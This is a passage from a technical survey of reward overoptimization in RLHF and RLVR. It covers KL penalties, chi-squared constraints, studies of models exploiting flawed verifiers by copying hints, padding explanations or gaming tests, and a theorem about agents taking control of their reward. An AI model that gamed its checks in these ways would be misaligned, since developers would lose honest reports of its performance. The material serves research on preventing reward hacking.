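Light-tailed errors can still cause problems when they depend on the true reward. Thomas, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had suggested in a forum comment that these problems might not arise if the error is light-tailed at every level of true reward, but the paper gives a counterexample in a footnote. Let the true reward V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero. The error is therefore light-tailed with mean zero at every level of true reward.

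A response can exceed a high threshold by having an exceptionally high true reward and no error, or by being mediocre and having a large error. Because the error has twice the standard deviation of the true reward, nearly all the responses above a high threshold are mediocre. Their average true reward appears to tend to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as the paper says. Mediocre responses with a true reward near 1 need slightly less error to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold. The average is 0.57 at a threshold of 10, 0.77 at 20 and 0.96 at 100. The counterexample still works because the average true reward stays bounded. As λ falls to zero, a KL penalty leads to the same limit.

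The problem in this example is that the reward model is accurate on excellent responses and noisy on mediocre ones. Removing errors from the best responses meant that none of them could be overrated, so they could no longer compete with overrated mediocre ones.

A small change makes optimization harmful. Suppose the noisy responses are the bad ones, with V between −3 and −2, and every other response gets its correct score. Only 2% of responses then have any error, and the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.96. Selecting responses above a threshold gives:

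| Proxy reward above | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 12.6 | −1.6 |

As the threshold increases, the average true reward rises from 0, then falls and settles at −2 at very high thresholds, even though the errors are light-tailed and have mean zero at every level of true reward.

If errors depend on true reward in practice, a KL penalty may not limit the damage even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa's team concluded that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They suggested looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, so that exploiting an error would not make responses worse.

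### Selecting noise and leaving familiar text

Gao and colleagues had already distinguished two ways optimizing a proxy can go wrong, using a taxonomy that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. *Regressional Goodhart* occurs when the proxy contains noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for favorable noise. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization moves the policy's outputs away from the text the reward model was trained on, and the relationship between proxy and true reward changes.

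For regressional Goodhart, they derived a formula. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, the average true reward of responses with proxy reward u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

True reward therefore rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in proxy reward. If the error has a quarter of the true reward's variance, that fraction is 0.8. The formula also holds approximately for any independent error with a small enough range, provided V is normal. Since the fraction is always positive, this kind of error can't make true reward fall as proxy reward rises. The researchers had observed such a fall, so they concluded that the error must be of a different kind or that another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

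Majka and El-Mhamdi removed the assumption of independence but kept the normal distributions. If C is the covariance between V and X, and V has the larger variance, then for a high threshold t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C).

If the true reward V has variance 1, the error X has variance 0.5, and the two are independent, raising the threshold by one unit raises the average true reward by 0.67. The increase is 0.62 if their covariance C is 0.3 and 0.78 if C is −0.3. Negative covariance helps here because a response with a high true reward tends to have a negative error, so it needs an even higher true reward to pass the threshold.

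This result complicates the claim that dependence explains overoptimization. When V and X are jointly normal, the average true reward is a straight-line function of the proxy reward, whatever their covariance. So if higher proxy scores indicate better responses on average at low scores, they also do at high scores. For true reward to rise and then fall, the relationship between error and true reward has to change as rewards become extreme, as it does in the example with noisy bad responses.

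Extremal Goodhart can explain such a change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on text in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to reward length, even in answers so long that extra words no longer help. They observed optimized policies writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

A made-up example shows how this fits with the tail measurements. Let L be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed under the reference policy. Suppose the proxy reward is U = L, but the true reward is V = L − L²/8, which peaks at L = 4. The error is L²/8, which is 0.125 at L = 1 but 8 at L = 8. The proxy reward is exactly normal, so it would pass every test for light tails, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.98.

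With a KL penalty, the optimal policy shifts the average length to 1/λ, at a KL divergence of 1/(2λ²). In terms of d, the gain in true reward is

√2 · d − d²/4.

This has the same form as d(α − βd), the law that Gao's team fitted to best-of-n sampling. The true reward peaks at 8 nats with a gain of 2, returns to its starting value at 32 nats, and then keeps falling.

Gao's team interpreted their fitted constants in a similar way. They took the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α as a measure of regressional Goodhart, because both describe a roughly constant effect of each additional unit of d. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and interpreted the lower β of larger reward models as a gain in robustness. These remain interpretations, because the experiments did not measure the two effects separately.

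### Omitted features and small errors

A reward model can also miss something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that allocates limited resources among several sources of value but whose proxy reward includes only some of them. It establishes the exact conditions under which indefinitely optimizing any incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily low true reward, as the agent takes resources from whatever the proxy omits.

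Suppose an agent divides two units of effort between accuracy a and clarity b, so that a + b = 2. The true reward is log a + log b, but the proxy is only log a. Starting from a = 0.5, moving effort to accuracy raises the true reward from −0.29 to a peak of 0 at a = 1. The true reward then drops to −1.66 at a = 1.9 and falls without limit as clarity approaches zero. The proxy reward never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in their sense, but the bound here does not stop the true reward from falling far below its starting value.

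The argument depends on the trade-off between features. A language model can often make a response both clearer and more accurate, so optimizing accuracy need not hurt clarity until such improvements run out. Gao and colleagues observed that their overoptimization curves are very similar to those from some of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that true reward can end up higher if the designer updates the proxy over time or lets it depend on every feature.

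Even a small reward error can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can move towards a final goal through an intermediate state. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives one-twentieth of the reward for the final goal. Pursuing the final goal means spending a very long time in an ordinary state, so the average reward is low. Staying in the intermediate state gives the highest average proxy reward, so the agent never pursues the final goal.

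That example has no KL penalty, but adding one does not remove the problem. Suppose a reward model correctly scores every response at 0, except for one that it overrates by 2 and that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts. Its average squared error is 0.000004, and a test on a few thousand responses would almost certainly find no error. With λ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the overrated response by exp(20), or about 485 million, and writes it 99.8% of the time. Even a policy limited to a KL divergence of 1 nat could write it about one time in ten. The error is bounded, so this failure does not depend on heavy tails. A low average error under the reference policy therefore does not guarantee a good optimized policy, even with a KL penalty, because optimization can make rare errors common.

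### Dependence or heavy tails?

When the researchers posted their results for independent errors on a forum in 2023, some readers thought such errors were the less likely cause of failure. One thought an optimized proxy was much more likely to fail because its error depended on the true reward. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, this reader argued, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. Similarly, an expert can usually recognize a good research proposal but may be fooled by one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. Another reader doubted that the equation U = V + X was a natural description, since it suggests that every proxy score contains the true reward plus some disturbance.

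One author agreed that extremal Goodhart was probably more important overall. But earlier work had already covered it, and the researchers wanted to show that optimization could fail even when the proxy and the goal don't conflict. They also defended independence as a rough approximation, because the features that make a rater irrationally approve of a response, such as a confident tone, might have little to do with its quality.

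In a later discussion, one author still expected errors to be heavy-tailed by default, and heavier-tailed than true reward, partly because reinforcement learning agents that hack their rewards often reach very high scores. But the author did not expect the errors to be independent of true reward, and thought the outcome would depend mostly on how good the responses with extreme errors were.

For reward models trained on human comparisons, the evidence favours dependence between the error and the true reward as the cause of overoptimization. The measured tails look light, and the proxy scores in the 2022 experiments grew about as fast as expected with light tails, yet true reward still fell. Heavy tails are a more serious concern for rewards such as profit or unlimited ratings.

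## How a policy can exploit its reward at little KL cost

Many language models now train on rewards that can only be 0 or 1, so the errors in those rewards can't be heavy-tailed. A program checks the answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and the response passes or fails. Lambert describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as the newest type of post-training.

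A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use a standard inequality to show that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can change the probability of any fixed set of responses, such as those that pass, by at most √(K/2). At 0.0003 nats this limit is 0.012, whereas errors with a t⁻³ tail allowed a policy to add 15 to its average reward at the same divergence. But √(K/2) reaches 1 at 2 nats, so the inequality no longer limits the change from that point on. Most of the trained policies in the earlier experiments had a divergence above 2 nats.

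### A rare exploit

Suppose a coding task is too hard for the reference policy, but the tests have a flaw. Once in 1,000 attempts the reference policy writes code that passes by exploiting the flaw, and otherwise it fails. The proxy reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, while the true reward is 0 either way.

A policy that always used the exploit would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The optimal penalized policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1/λ):

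| λ | Responses that use the exploit | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 6.9 |

The exploit takes over quite suddenly when the KL penalty coefficient λ falls below about 0.145. If the reference policy found the exploit once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand, the threshold would be 0.072. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer therefore halves the penalty needed to suppress it.

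The same table would apply to a correct solution that the reference policy found once in 1,000 attempts. Developers use RLVR largely to turn rare successes into reliable ones, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit would also suppress much of the learning they want.

If the reference policy produces both correct solutions and exploits, the optimal policy raises their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy solves the task in 1% of attempts and exploits the flaw in 0.1%. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy solves the task in 90.5% of attempts and exploits the flaw in 9.1%, so it passes 99.6% of the time. Correct solutions still outnumber exploits ten to one, but exploits are about 90 times as common as under the reference policy.

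Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only the policy, the reference policy and the rewards from the verifier (the program that checks responses) can guarantee fewer exploits without reducing correct responses. Some of the responses that the verifier accepts are correct and the others are exploits. If these labels were swapped, the verifier would still accept the same responses, so training would receive the same rewards and make the same updates. An update that reduced exploits without reducing correct responses under the original labels would therefore reduce correct responses without reducing exploits under the swapped ones. As Moya and colleagues put it, a KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change.

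The proof covers every possible labelling, including ones in which the reference policy prefers exploits to correct answers. A designer may have reason to think that the reference policy rarely exploits anything, which the proof does not assume. If that is correct, a small enough divergence from the reference policy keeps exploits rare.

### Recipes without a penalty

GRPO, the algorithm behind much of this training, originally included a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, presents an influential recipe that removes it. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary when a model is learning to reason at length, because the model can move far from its starting point, whereas RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without moving the model far. Because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, the recipe instead uses a rule that gives 1 for a final answer equivalent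 to the correct one and −1 otherwise.

This reasoning is sound if the rule makes no mistakes, because then there is no reward hacking for a penalty to prevent. The DAPO team tried to get close to this by rewriting maths problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can easily check. Tests of code are rarely so complete, and the reasoning does not cover cases where the check is wrong.

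The paper also does not measure the effect of removing the penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, after training with plain GRPO, and 50 after training with the full recipe. The paper breaks this gain down into five steps, none of which is the removal of the KL term.

*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, also adopts DAPO's change, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective with a pass/fail reward and no KL term. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also omit the penalty, while Kimi K2 keeps it.

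DAPO keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. This slows an exploit but does not limit its total growth over many rounds. DAPO also raises the upper limit on that factor from the usual 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. If an exploit depended on one token with a probability of 0.001, growth at the limit would make that token nearly certain in about 28 rounds instead of 38.

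Even where a recipe keeps the KL penalty, GRPO can weaken it, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses before weighing them against the penalty. If one response in a group of 16 passes, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division makes the gap between passing and failing about four times as large. For that group, λ = 0.2 acts like 0.05. The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward never exceeds 0.5, so the effective coefficient stays at roughly 0.1 or less as the exploit spreads. In the example above, a policy that should have used the exploit 13% of the time would end up using it at least 96% of the time. The same normalization that limits the effect of heavy-tailed rewards therefore strengthens the incentive to use rare exploits.

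### Measuring hacking with and without a penalty

Few studies have varied the KL penalty and measured reward hacking directly. In the maths experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty reduced a small model's accuracy when a rule checked the answers, but it kept a larger model from failing almost completely when the judge was easy to fool.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps explain why the penalty can either help or hurt. It studies a policy that learns many prompts at once, so learning from one prompt changes the responses to others. This sharing suppressed or spread hacking, depending on the experimental settings. With plain gradient descent, the policy's hacking rate ranged from 5% to 100%, and its accuracy from 93% to 0%. A policy that learned each prompt separately always hacked less than its base model.

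The penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model's mix of correct and hacked responses. In a setting where sharing had suppressed hacking, raising λ to 0.3 removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% over ten runs. Such a penalty helps only when training would otherwise reach a worse mix than the base model's.

Moya and colleagues derived a condition for when training makes the mix worse. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses, and let q be the hacked share of accepted responses. Without a penalty, q grows when

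(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also pushes the policy towards hacks. It can also be negative, which holds hacking back. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so more hacking can lead to still more hacking.

In a simulated problem with a simple policy, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4q, where q is the hacked share of accepted responses, so hacking should initially grow only if q was more than a quarter. When the hacked share started at 10%, correctness improved as the reward rose. When it started at 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and when it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

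The effect was much larger in a language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the rest, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. Both kinds of answer passed the verifier, so if the model reproduced that balance, the optimal penalized policy would preserve it for any λ. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the verifier on 99.4% of test prompts but answered only 2.2% correctly.

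The result reversed when the researchers audited accepted responses and used the correctness labels to push the policy away from hacks. Accuracy reached 97.2%, or 95.2% when they audited a quarter of the accepted responses. Unlike a KL penalty, audits identify which accepted responses are wrong.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made only a marginal difference in environments whose scoring rules contained loopholes. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, and periodic resets of the trained weights helped little more. These results are consistent with the pass/fail example if the KL coefficients were low enough for loophole exploitation to dominate, but a larger coefficient might have changed the outcome.

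Some exploits require very little KL divergence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on coding tasks in which they could exploit the tests, then measured how often they did so on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% afterwards. If the policy changed nothing else, this increase would require a divergence of only 0.17 nats per response. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in code, the rate rose from 4% in the base model to 41% after all its training, which would require at least 0.67 nats. A KL controller with a target of several nats would allow either change.

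Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) made the most exact measurement of hacking under a bounded reward in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which give 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check them all to find which features determined the decision, so the true reward can be computed without a gold model or human judges.

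One flawed verifier checked whether the features that the model cited were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the outcome. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. Longer lists of features only exaggerate what the model already did, so this exploit would probably have been harder to block with a KL penalty than one that the reference policy almost never produced.

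### Imitators cannot rule out simple behaviour

In the pass/fail example, the reference policy already used the exploit occasionally. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even a reference policy that imitates trustworthy people, who would never use the exploit, can give such behaviour enough probability for an agent to adopt it with only a small KL penalty.

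KL regularization can fail partly because KL divergence is not symmetric. Training an imitator reduces the divergence of people's behaviour from the imitator's, which can be small even if the imitator sometimes does things no person would do. Suppose the imitator takes an action 1% of the time that people never take, but otherwise matches them. The divergence of people from the imitator is then about 0.01 nats. A KL penalty measured against the imitator is zero for a policy identical to it, even though that policy's divergence from people is infinite.

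The main theorem concerns an agent that acts over one long life. People choose the early actions, and an idealized predictor learns from them what a person would do next. This predictor, Solomonoff induction, assigns a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ to each n-bit computer program that might be generating the behaviour, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. After the early actions, the agent takes over, with the predictor as its reference policy and a computable reward between 0 and 1.

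Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy can get as close as desired to the highest achievable reward, as the predictor estimates it, with a KL divergence from the predictor of less than

log 2 · [ K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d ] nats.

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the reward, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event. K(u) is the length of the shortest program that computes the number u, which is the target reward multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d accounts for the code that searches through policies. The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than its proof supports. The divergence is measured over the rest of the agent's life, for the observations that make it largest.

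The proof pairs each program that imitates people with a slightly longer one that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward. Since E has never happened, both programs have predicted all the data equally well, so the longer program keeps the share of weight that its length gave it at the start. When E happens, the predictor must therefore assign at least that much probability to pursuing reward, even if nobody would ever behave that way.

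If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the predictor would give them a relative weight of about one in a million, and adopting them would add 13.9 nats of KL divergence. This total would be the same however long the agent followed them. Until E happens, the agent can imitate the predictor, which uses none of its KL budget.

Real instructions would be longer. A hundred characters of code at 8 bits each would come to 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than the 10 or 20 nats a developer might allow for a single response. The theorem is most worrying for an agent whose KL allowance accumulates over a long life, because at 10 nats per response the total would pass 555 nats after 56 responses.

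The theorem does not prove that the high-reward policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward requires something unsafe, such as taking control of the mechanism that supplies the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy. They argue that in those settings, regularization fails a minimum requirement for safety if it cannot prevent near-maximal reward.

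### Why more data does not solve it

More examples of human behaviour make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations. But the bound depends on whether some simple event has not happened yet, not on the number of examples, and more data can only make such events somewhat harder to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because the agent's Tth step is always new when it happens, and some enormous values of T, such as a trillion, have very short descriptions. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

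### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen's team tested part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. A trained policy and unmodified Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The policy wrote the teacher's lines, while Mixtral wrote the student's and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the policy a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

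The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the policy discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible. When the penalty was large enough to prevent that, the policy never learned much. The pass/fail table has the same sharp switch between these two outcomes. The researchers instead built a policy with a strict KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

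The policy learned to have the teacher say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty exchanges use so few tokens that many fit into one episode. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in even more. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to continued silence, so continuing it added almost no KL divergence.

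GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The less optimized policy usually won:

| Comparison | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always show a behaviour that the reference policy shows in only one of about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of every 22,000 real conversations that someone might collect for training. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the human writing that Mixtral imitates.

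Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total KL budget halved the average divergence per token. The policy with a budget of 10 nats was silent about as often as before, and the one with 20 nats was silent more often. In a long conversation, a low KL divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that the policy's behaviour has changed little, because the change adds to the total divergence only once.

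The experiment covers three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because it had not learned to earn much reward. The results support the claim that an agent can, with little KL divergence, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. They do not test whether the best way to earn reward is simple, because silence happened to be simple and to earn high reward in this setup.

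### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the reference policy. They show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of difference between policies, would do worse. Under that limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference policy imitates people perfectly. A KL constraint at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

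An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses, so an action gets some probability if any hypothesis gives it some. The proposed pessimistic imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of its most plausible hypotheses assigns. Suppose one of these hypotheses gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it requests help from a person.

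If the set contains the correct description of how people behave, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to anything people would never do, so a policy with finite KL divergence from the imitator can't do it either. By keeping more hypotheses, a designer can raise the probability that the set contains the correct description as high as desired, but this also leads to more disagreement among the hypotheses and more requests for help.

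Those requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite. The total number of requests can still be unlimited, for example if the probability of asking at step t falls like t^(−0.4).

The remedy is untested because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or approximate it well. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible hypothesis. They also acknowledge that an agent limited to what people might do may never use the full abilities of a superhuman system.

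### How closely language models resemble the ideal imitator

Training a language model on text minimizes the same divergence that an ideal Bayesian predictor keeps small, although the model does not explicitly enumerate programs or apply Bayes' rule. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Mixtral's tendency to continue a silent conversation is consistent with this view.

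The resemblance is weaker for taking control of one's own reward, the behaviour that matters most in the theorem. Saying nothing is simple, but taking control of one's reward could require a long and complicated series of actions, even though the goal is simple to describe. Solomonoff induction gives the whole series a high probability because a short program could search for it. A language model of limited size might give each unusual step a low probability, in which case the total KL divergence would keep growing. Cohen and colleagues say that their reference model and training were both too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Their policy was a single trained layer that read Mixtral's internal activations.

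Unlike in the experiment, developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning, which probably makes a silent teacher much less likely than it was under Mixtral. But the fine-tuned model still imitates its training data, which contains far fewer examples of good answers than of ordinary text, so it may be less certain about what a good assistant would do in an unfamiliar situation.

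The theorem also assumes one continuous interaction, with no resets. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh would incur the KL penalty for switching behaviour every time, and a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats allows only 14 or 29 bits of extra instructions. An agent that performs a task with hundreds of steps incurs that penalty once and keeps the new behaviour until the task ends.

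## Which other constraints limit the damage

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response a million times more likely adds only 13.8 nats, even if the policy then produces nothing else. Several alternative constraints penalize such large changes more heavily or forbid them. They limit the damage from a wider range of reward errors but give up more of the benefit of training.

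### Matching the constraint to the error

Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response y. The average error X under the trained policy is the average of w · X under the reference policy. This average becomes large if w is large where X is large, so a constraint on w limits the damage only if X has thin enough tails.

With a KL limit, the average error is at most

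s · log E₀[exp(X/s)] + s · KL

for any positive s, where E₀ is the average under the reference policy. This is useful only if exp(X/s) has a finite average for some s, which a heavy upper tail rules out.

Chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm with the ratio itself:

χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1.

Since w − 1 averages zero under the reference policy, the rise in the average error equals the average of (w − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

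rise in average error ≤ (standard deviation of X) · √χ².

This bound requires only that the error has finite variance. A cap on w gives a finite bound even when only the mean error is finite. If no response may become more than C times as likely as under the reference policy, the average error can't exceed the reference policy's average error over its worst 1/C of responses.

The example with the t⁻³ tail, where raising the probability of a rare extreme error lifted the mean by 15 at almost no KL divergence, shows how differently the three measures behave:

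| Threshold | Rise in mean error | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 10⁶ | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ |
| 10⁹ | 15 | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁹ |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence approaches zero but the chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the threshold. The error's variance is 0.75, so any policy that raises the mean error by 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300. The achievable minimum is higher, about 665, because probabilities cannot be negative.

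A chi-squared penalty fails in the same way when the error has infinite variance. Suppose the error's tail probability falls like t^(−1.5), so its mean is 3 but its variance is infinite. Raising the probability of errors above t to 10/t increases the mean by about 30, and the resulting χ² is 100/√t. That is 0.1 at a threshold of a million and 0.001 at ten billion, so the penalty becomes too small to prevent the increase. Capping the probability ratio at 1,000 still limits the average error, but only to 300.

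A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits KL divergence, because χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1. The reverse does not hold, as the table shows. By the same inequality, a policy 10 nats from its starting point has a χ² of at least 22,000, so a small chi-squared limit rules out much of the drift that is normal in RLHF.

### What the stricter constraints change

A chi-squared penalty also changes the form of the optimal policy. Maximizing the average of U − λχ² gives

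π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (U(y) − τ) / (2λ)),

where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability therefore grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially.

In the earlier example with three summaries, the reference policy wrote the terse summary A, the good summary B and the overrated summary C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and only B had any true reward. This table shows each constraint at the setting that gives the highest true reward:

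| Constraint | A | B | C | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Ratio cap of 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The stricter constraints do better because the reference policy rarely wrote C. If it had written C with probability 0.3 and B with 0.1, the best possible averages would have been only 0.11, 0.14 and 0.25. Finding the best setting also requires knowing the true reward. With λ = 0.05 for either penalty, or a cap of 10, the policy writes almost only C.

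Chi-squared penalties are especially effective against very rare errors. If a response is overrated by 2 and the reference policy writes it once in a million attempts, a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 lets its frequency rise to 99.8%, while a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient lets it rise to 11 in a million.

Useful behaviour can be as rare as an exploit. Suppose a policy solves a coding task once in 1,000 attempts and earns 1 for success. With λ = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum solves it 96% of the time and the chi-squared optimum only 0.6%. As with a KL penalty, any λ small enough to allow the improvement would also allow an equally rare exploit. Moya and colleagues prove that a KL penalty cannot selectively suppress exploits. Their proof also covers chi-squared penalties and ratio caps, because they too use only the policy, the reference policy and the reward.

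### A guarantee based on correlation

The bound on the average error can also guarantee a gain in true reward, because if proxy reward rises by more than the error can, true reward must rise too. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives such a guarantee from a new definition of a reasonable proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues reasoned that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. They therefore call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy. Earlier definitions were too strict. One counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Another required the two rewards to differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere, although real proxies can be very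 wrong in unusual situations.

They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But the optimized cars block a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on it flows freely while the cars stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely.

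Theorem 5.1 applies to any policy that takes no action in a state where the base policy would never take it. If σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, then

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The proof uses z_U and z_V, the proxy and true rewards shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, z_U − r · z_V, has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

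To maximize the guaranteed gain, a designer subtracts λ√χ² from the average proxy reward, with λ = σ_U√(1 − r²). A more accurate proxy needs a smaller penalty. Unlike the usual KL coefficient, this λ could be estimated before training by having people score a sample of the base policy's outputs. The sample would probably miss very rare errors, though, so the estimated correlation r could be too high.

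The guarantee is conservative. In the earlier example where only bad responses received noisy scores, the correlation was 0.96 and the true reward had a standard deviation of 1. Keeping responses with a proxy reward above 2 raised the average true reward by 2.3, but the theorem guarantees a gain of only about 0.5. With a threshold of 3, the average true reward rose to 2.9, but the guaranteed gain is below zero. A designer who relied on the theorem would have stopped well before the peak. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the theorem subtracts at least 46 standard deviations even for a correlation of 0.95, so it gives no useful bound for a policy that has drifted that far.

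Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed gain can be zero or less for every policy even when some policy would improve both rewards. This can happen at any correlation between 0 and 1. In such cases, their objective avoids reward hacking by leaving the base policy unchanged, so it also produces no improvement.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in outcomes

The theorem defines drift as the difference between two policies' *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with earlier steps counting for more. RLHF usually penalizes the difference between action distributions instead, which is how differently the two policies would act in the same state.

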